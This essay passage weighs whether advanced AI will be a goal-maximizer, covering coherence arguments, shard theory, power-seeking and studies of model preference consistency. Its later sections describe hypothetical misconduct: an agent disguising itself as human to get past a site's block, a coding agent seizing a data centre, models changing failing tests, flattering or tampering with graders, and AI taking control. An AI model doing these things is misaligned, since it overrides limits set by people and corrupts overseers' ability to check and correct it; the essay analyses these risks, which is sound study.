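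This is the strongest objection to using Minsky's picture as a guide to advanced AI. A system that throws money away like this is not acting competently, and a very capable one would presumably notice and correct the fault. According to the coherence argument, it would end up acting as if it were maximizing expected utility. By the same reasoning, people could not expect to catch such a system in a mistake, since it would probably have found the mistake first.

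### Replies to the coherence argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he writes out such a function for a system with a known policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

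By this measure even the child with the drum is a perfect maximizer, scoring 3 for three swaps. Calling the $3 a loss assumes that the child cares about money and toys but not about how it got them. That is a reasonable assumption about a child, but it doesn't come from the mathematics.

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. One can describe it as maximizing expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences. It might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the reason to expect goal-directed AI is what people choose to build, since intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

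He makes a similar point about the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a function over whole histories mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, it is slightly wrong but almost harmless. The danger comes from simpler functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as what people care about.

Some claims about maximizing are still informative despite Shah's construction. His function is as long as the full record of the system's behaviour, so nobody could write it down without already knowing what the system will do. By contrast, the claim that a system is trying to win at chess is short and helps predict its next move. Shah expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to represent it explicitly.

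Another reply is that a system can avoid being exploited without ranking every option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the child now swaps only when all three parts agree. Build objects to giving up the blocks for the drum, Noise to giving up the drum for the doll, and Cuddle to giving up the doll for the blocks, so the child refuses all three swaps and this money pump fails. The child is not indifferent between the toys, because an indifferent child would trade the blocks for the drum and a biscuit, and this one might still refuse. Its preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

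The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the coherence argument as a prediction about AI systems at least as cognitively capable as people. He concludes that it fails, but thinks more careful arguments can replace it. He recommends using several models of advanced AI together, and suggests that working out what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than finding the right formula for how it decides.

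### Whether the parts can combine

Refusing every swap that any part dislikes is safe, but it can leave every part worse off than it could be. Suppose one swap gives Noise 10 units of utility and takes 1 from Build, and another does the reverse. If each part has a veto, the child makes neither swap. If they could agree to accept both, each would be 9 better off. A mind that accepted every deal with a positive total would be maximizing the sum of its parts' utilities. Parts that learn to bargain can therefore add up to something much more like a maximizer, even if no one designed it.

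Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, criticizes the defenders of shard theory, which holds that learning gives people and AI systems many separate impulses, or shards, each active in particular situations. He thinks they are so keen to refute the maximizer picture that they ignore how goal-directed agents might emerge from collections of shards. He proposes a hierarchy in which simple habits combine into larger parts, which become more goal-directed further up. For example, a person's ordinary concern for other people might grow into a utilitarian part of the mind that judges everything by its effect on total welfare. Ngo credits the basic idea of this hierarchy to Minsky.

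Minsky allowed that larger groups of agents might negotiate where small ones could not, and Travers suggested at the end of his thesis that conflicting agents could take their disputes to a mediator with a memory of earlier cases. Training may also reduce conflict. Defenders of shard theory expect a baby to learn not to keep turning back and forth between a drink and a friendly adult, because a baby that does this gets neither.

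But Ngo thinks the result need not resemble Bostrom's sand-counter, which has one final goal fixed from the start. In his account, people begin with a few vague values and find strategies that serve them, and some of these strategies become values themselves. Someone might take up music to make friends and end up caring about music for its own sake. An AI system that developed this way could get steadily better at pursuing its goals while the goals kept changing. Researchers can measure how far today's models have moved towards a consistent set of preferences.

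## What the critique does to arguments about AI risk

*Nightmares of Reason* is about the Vietnam War and AI research and does not discuss superintelligent machines, but Travers's account of McNamara's career is useful for thinking about them. McNamara's failure in government is a reason to doubt that skill at pursuing goals works equally well on every kind of problem. The war still killed vast numbers of people, so his failure is not reassuring. Travers asks whether McNamara could have been a good man "caught up in a bad system", with a worldview that blinded him to the effects of what he did. If so, an organization can do terrible harm even when nobody in it means to and it isn't good at reaching its own goals.

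### Corporations as hostile AI

Some writers think that people who fear a hostile AI should look at corporations. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, discusses a story about an AI whose makers press a button whenever it gets an answer right. The AI wants button presses, and it eventually realizes that the best way to get them is to kill everyone and have a machine press the button. The post compares this AI to existing companies.

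*Multinational corporations as optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, explains the comparison in more detail. A publicly held company exists to make as much money as possible. Most of its employees may care about other things, but their pay and job descriptions direct them towards that goal, and the procedures they follow are like programs run by hand. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* similarly applies the standard risk argument to organizations.

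It would be odd for someone who denies that minds are maximizers to say that corporations maximize profit, since a corporation is, if anything, more divided than a mind. Its sales staff promise features that its engineers don't want to build, and its managers protect their own departments. In the LessWrong discussion *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), one argument is that a group's preferences may be circular, like those of the child with the drum. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

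The comparison still makes sense if a company can push steadily towards profit while being a poor maximizer. A factory can poison a river without having consistent preferences. But the same could be true of AI systems, so showing that a system is not a maximizer does not show that it is safe.

Defenders of the risk argument reply that corporations are not superintelligent. A corporation is limited by how fast its staff can think, and its staff can refuse an order or call a newspaper. It also needs living customers. A rogue AI could kill everybody, whereas a dominant organization would presumably keep some people alive. One answer is that such an organization would be ideal for a rogue AI to take over, since it would already have gathered the resources in one place. That may be true, but the danger would still be the one Bostrom describes, and corporations would only be a way for it to arise.

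### Whether advanced AI will pursue goals

The work of Minsky, Agre and Dreyfus most weakens the premise that advanced AI will pursue goals, at least if a goal means something like calculating the decimals of pi, Bostrom's example. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why writers on AI risk so often assume that a machine will have a single, unchanging final goal. These writers imagine an outer layer that holds the goal and decides when to use each of the machine's abilities. nostalgebraist calls such a machine a *wrapper-mind* and points out that people function without this layer. Someone can play chess ruthlessly all morning and then stop for lunch without any part of their mind calculating that this best serves their purpose in life.

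*Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* raises the related question of why people and organizations haven't turned themselves into utility maximizers, if doing so would get them more of what they want. If it wouldn't, why would an AGI become one? Part of the answer may be that people and organizations can't make the change. Nobody can rewrite their own brain, but a developer can retrain a model every few months, so the lack of human maximizers is weak evidence about what machines will become.

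Grace (2021) defends the premise in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* against Shah, who had argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an intelligent system need not have goals. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She thinks coherence arguments still imply that systems are under pressure to become goal-directed, which is a weaker claim than that every intelligent system must become so.

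Commercial pressure also favors AI systems that pursue goals. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its deliveries wants the goods to arrive, so when a port closes, it will prefer an agent that finds another route over one that reports the closure and waits. The agent might have several goals, pick up new ones, and drop a delivery when someone cancels it. It would be pursuing goals in the ordinary sense without being a wrapper-mind, and a version of the premise that requires only goal pursuit in that sense is hard to deny.

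### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

Travers's critique leaves the orthogonality thesis almost unchanged, because Bostrom claims only that combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A mind made of many small processes could still contain some horrible ones.

Dreyfus's work does suggest an objection. If people can tell what is relevant only because they care about things, then a machine that coped well in the human world would need to share many human concerns, and it might be impossible to build a brilliant machine that cared only about counting sand. Language models make this hard to believe, since they learned what matters to people from text, and someone can know what people care about without sharing their concerns, as a successful swindler does.

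Minsky's and Ngo's accounts give a better reason to doubt that goals can vary freely in practice. If a system's values develop from the strategies it learns, its developers can't choose its abilities and then add a goal separately. Some combinations on Bostrom's graph would then be very unlikely to result from training, though still possible.

Yudkowsky thinks training is worse at correcting goals than at correcting beliefs. If a model has a false belief about how water flows, it will make bad predictions, and training will adjust the model until its predictions improve. But a model with an unwanted goal may do exactly what its developers want in every situation they test, in which case training has nothing to correct. This argument applies equally to a model with many untidy goals and a model with one.

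### Whether AI would seek power

Whether instrumental convergence applies to a system depends on how the system chooses its actions. Suppose a coding agent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing a program by ordinary work, and seizing a data centre first would raise this to 96 per cent. If the agent always takes the action most likely to result in a finished program, it will seize the data centre.

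But training may instead have given the agent the habits of a good programmer, who reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests. This agent might fully understand the argument for seizing the data centre and still not be moved by it. One LessWrong writer calls this *shaped cognition*, and it is close to Dreyfus's account of experts. The same writer admits that people also reason from ends to means, and that nobody could have reached the Moon otherwise. Developers want AI systems to take on projects of that size, so they have a reason to train systems that do more than follow good habits.

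Yudkowsky replies that the danger comes from facts about the world, not from the details of how a machine searches. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search for ways to make paperclips can find that plan. But engineers train the system, and training affects which plans it considers and which it will carry out, so the result isn't a random choice from all the plans that would work. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument answer that training happens in the same world, so it may favour systems that find such plans.

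The critique therefore weakens the claim that any highly capable system will seek power, but not the claims that power is useful and that a system pursuing a difficult, distant goal against opposition will have a reason to acquire some.

The critique also weakens the argument that a slightly wrong goal would lead to catastrophe. A system built like one of Minsky's difference-engines would stop when it reached its goal, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker. In a mind with several values, a part that values clean air might object to a plan that would use up all the air. Neither is a reliable safeguard, though, because businesses have goals with no natural end, such as profit, and the part that objects may lose, as *wreck* usually loses to *build* in Travers's program.

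### When a false picture shapes the machine

Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, thinks a false picture of the mind could be dangerous. People often picture an intelligent being as an unchanging algorithm that takes in observations and sends out actions. Flint says this picture works so well that people have forgotten it is a model, as if engineers had treated a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump for so long that they no longer saw any difference. If people believe they are fundamentally like this, they will assume any other intelligent thing must be too. They will then build machines that do fit the model, and Flint fears these machines will take over the world.

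If Flint is right, someone can accept Travers's complaint about AI's narrow models of intelligence and worry more about AI as a result. Intelligence would not require a machine like Bostrom's, but engineers might build one because they thought it did. However, the influence of theories of mind on engineers is easy to exaggerate. Language models began as text predictors, and their developers added reinforcement learning largely because it made the models better at useful tasks, a reason they would have had whatever they believed about people.

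### Evidence from current models

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested how consistent language models' preferences are. For their paper *Utility Engineering*, they wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, allowing for some randomness, and checked how well it predicted the model's other choices. The fit was better for more capable models. Circular preferences were also rarer in these models, and in the largest the chance of finding one was below 1 per cent.

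This result counts against the expectation that capable systems would stay as divided as Minsky's child, and it is roughly what Grace's argument implies. But the researchers made the models answer "A" or "B", which is a poor way to discover incomplete preferences, like those of the child who refuses every swap. Answers about imaginary outcomes are also weak evidence about behaviour, since a person can rank ten charities consistently and give to none of them.

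*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele and colleagues published in 2026, is about how models fail. The researchers separate two sources of error: *bias*, which is the same on every attempt at a task, and *variance*, which comes from differences between attempts. In its simplest form their measure is

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Suppose a model has to estimate a number whose true value is 10. If it answers 13 every time, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is right, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. A capable maximizer with the wrong goal should miss in the same direction each time, as in the first case.

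The tests included science questions and coding tasks. More of the models' error came from variance the longer they spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

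That would support Travers's argument, but incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, and it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, the total error drops from 18 to 4 while incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A system with a steady goal can also produce varied results. A chess player who loses one game by blundering a queen and the next by running out of time was trying to win both. A system that pursued an unwanted goal only when it saw a good opportunity might show no sign of that goal in ordinary tests.

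The two papers' findings are compatible, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked to and still stray from a long task halfway through.

### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denies in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says that Anthropic's researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complex. He is also sceptical of predictions from first principles about how training will generalize, because they have so often been wrong.

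Amodei still expects danger. Models learn from a lot of fiction in which AIs rebel against people, and he thinks this might shape their behavior. They might also take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or develop something like a paranoid personality. Such a system could do enormous damage without having calculated that power would serve its goals.

A critic on LessWrong replies that Amodei himself fails to generalize, because he overlooks how well the theory works outside his own field. The critic argues that strong evidence from markets, biology and human conflict shows that power is useful, and that current models show little sign of seeking it because they are not yet very powerful. The critic adds that even if one developer built a powerful system that didn't seek power, somebody else could build a stronger one that did. Another participant objects that this last point is about reckless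 developers, a different problem from the one Amodei was discussing.

The critic's explanation is hard to test, because however well a system behaves, the critic can always say it isn't powerful enough yet. Agre's advice to critics had a similar weakness. The critic could still be right, and waiting to find out might be dangerous.

### Danger without a maximizer

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that asking whether a rogue machine will escape control distracts from a more basic danger. He worries most about the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. A perfectly obedient system could help someone build a weapon. Nielsen thinks many people find the rogue machine implausible and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk along with it. Travers's critique does not bear on the more basic danger, which would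 be the same whether or not the system was a maximizer.

Agents can also cause trouble while doing ordinary tasks. Suppose someone asks an agent to collect figures from a website that blocks automated visitors. The agent might disguise itself as a human visitor when it should have stopped and reported the problem.

To behave like this, an agent needs only a task and a habit of trying something else when it gets stuck, not a final goal. The same habit makes a delivery agent useful when a port closes. Agre and Chapman's account of improvising agents fits this behaviour, but so does a small-scale version of instrumental convergence, in which the agent gets around the restriction because it is in the way of the task. The agent's behaviour alone would not show which account is better.

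Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, fears a much worse outcome, in which AI systems take control away from people. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models may learn to game the grading. For example, a coding model might get a good score by changing a test that its program fails. A more powerful model might interfere with the people or computers that do the grading, much as in the story about the button.

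A model could do this without having a utility function that covers every possible future. But if Minsky and the shard theorists are right about how minds develop, it might learn only separate tricks, one for fooling coding tests and another for flattering human graders, and never connect them. To take over, it would have to plan ahead across many different situations. In Ngo's account, small habits combine into larger, more goal-directed parts, which is one way a model could get from the tricks to the planning.
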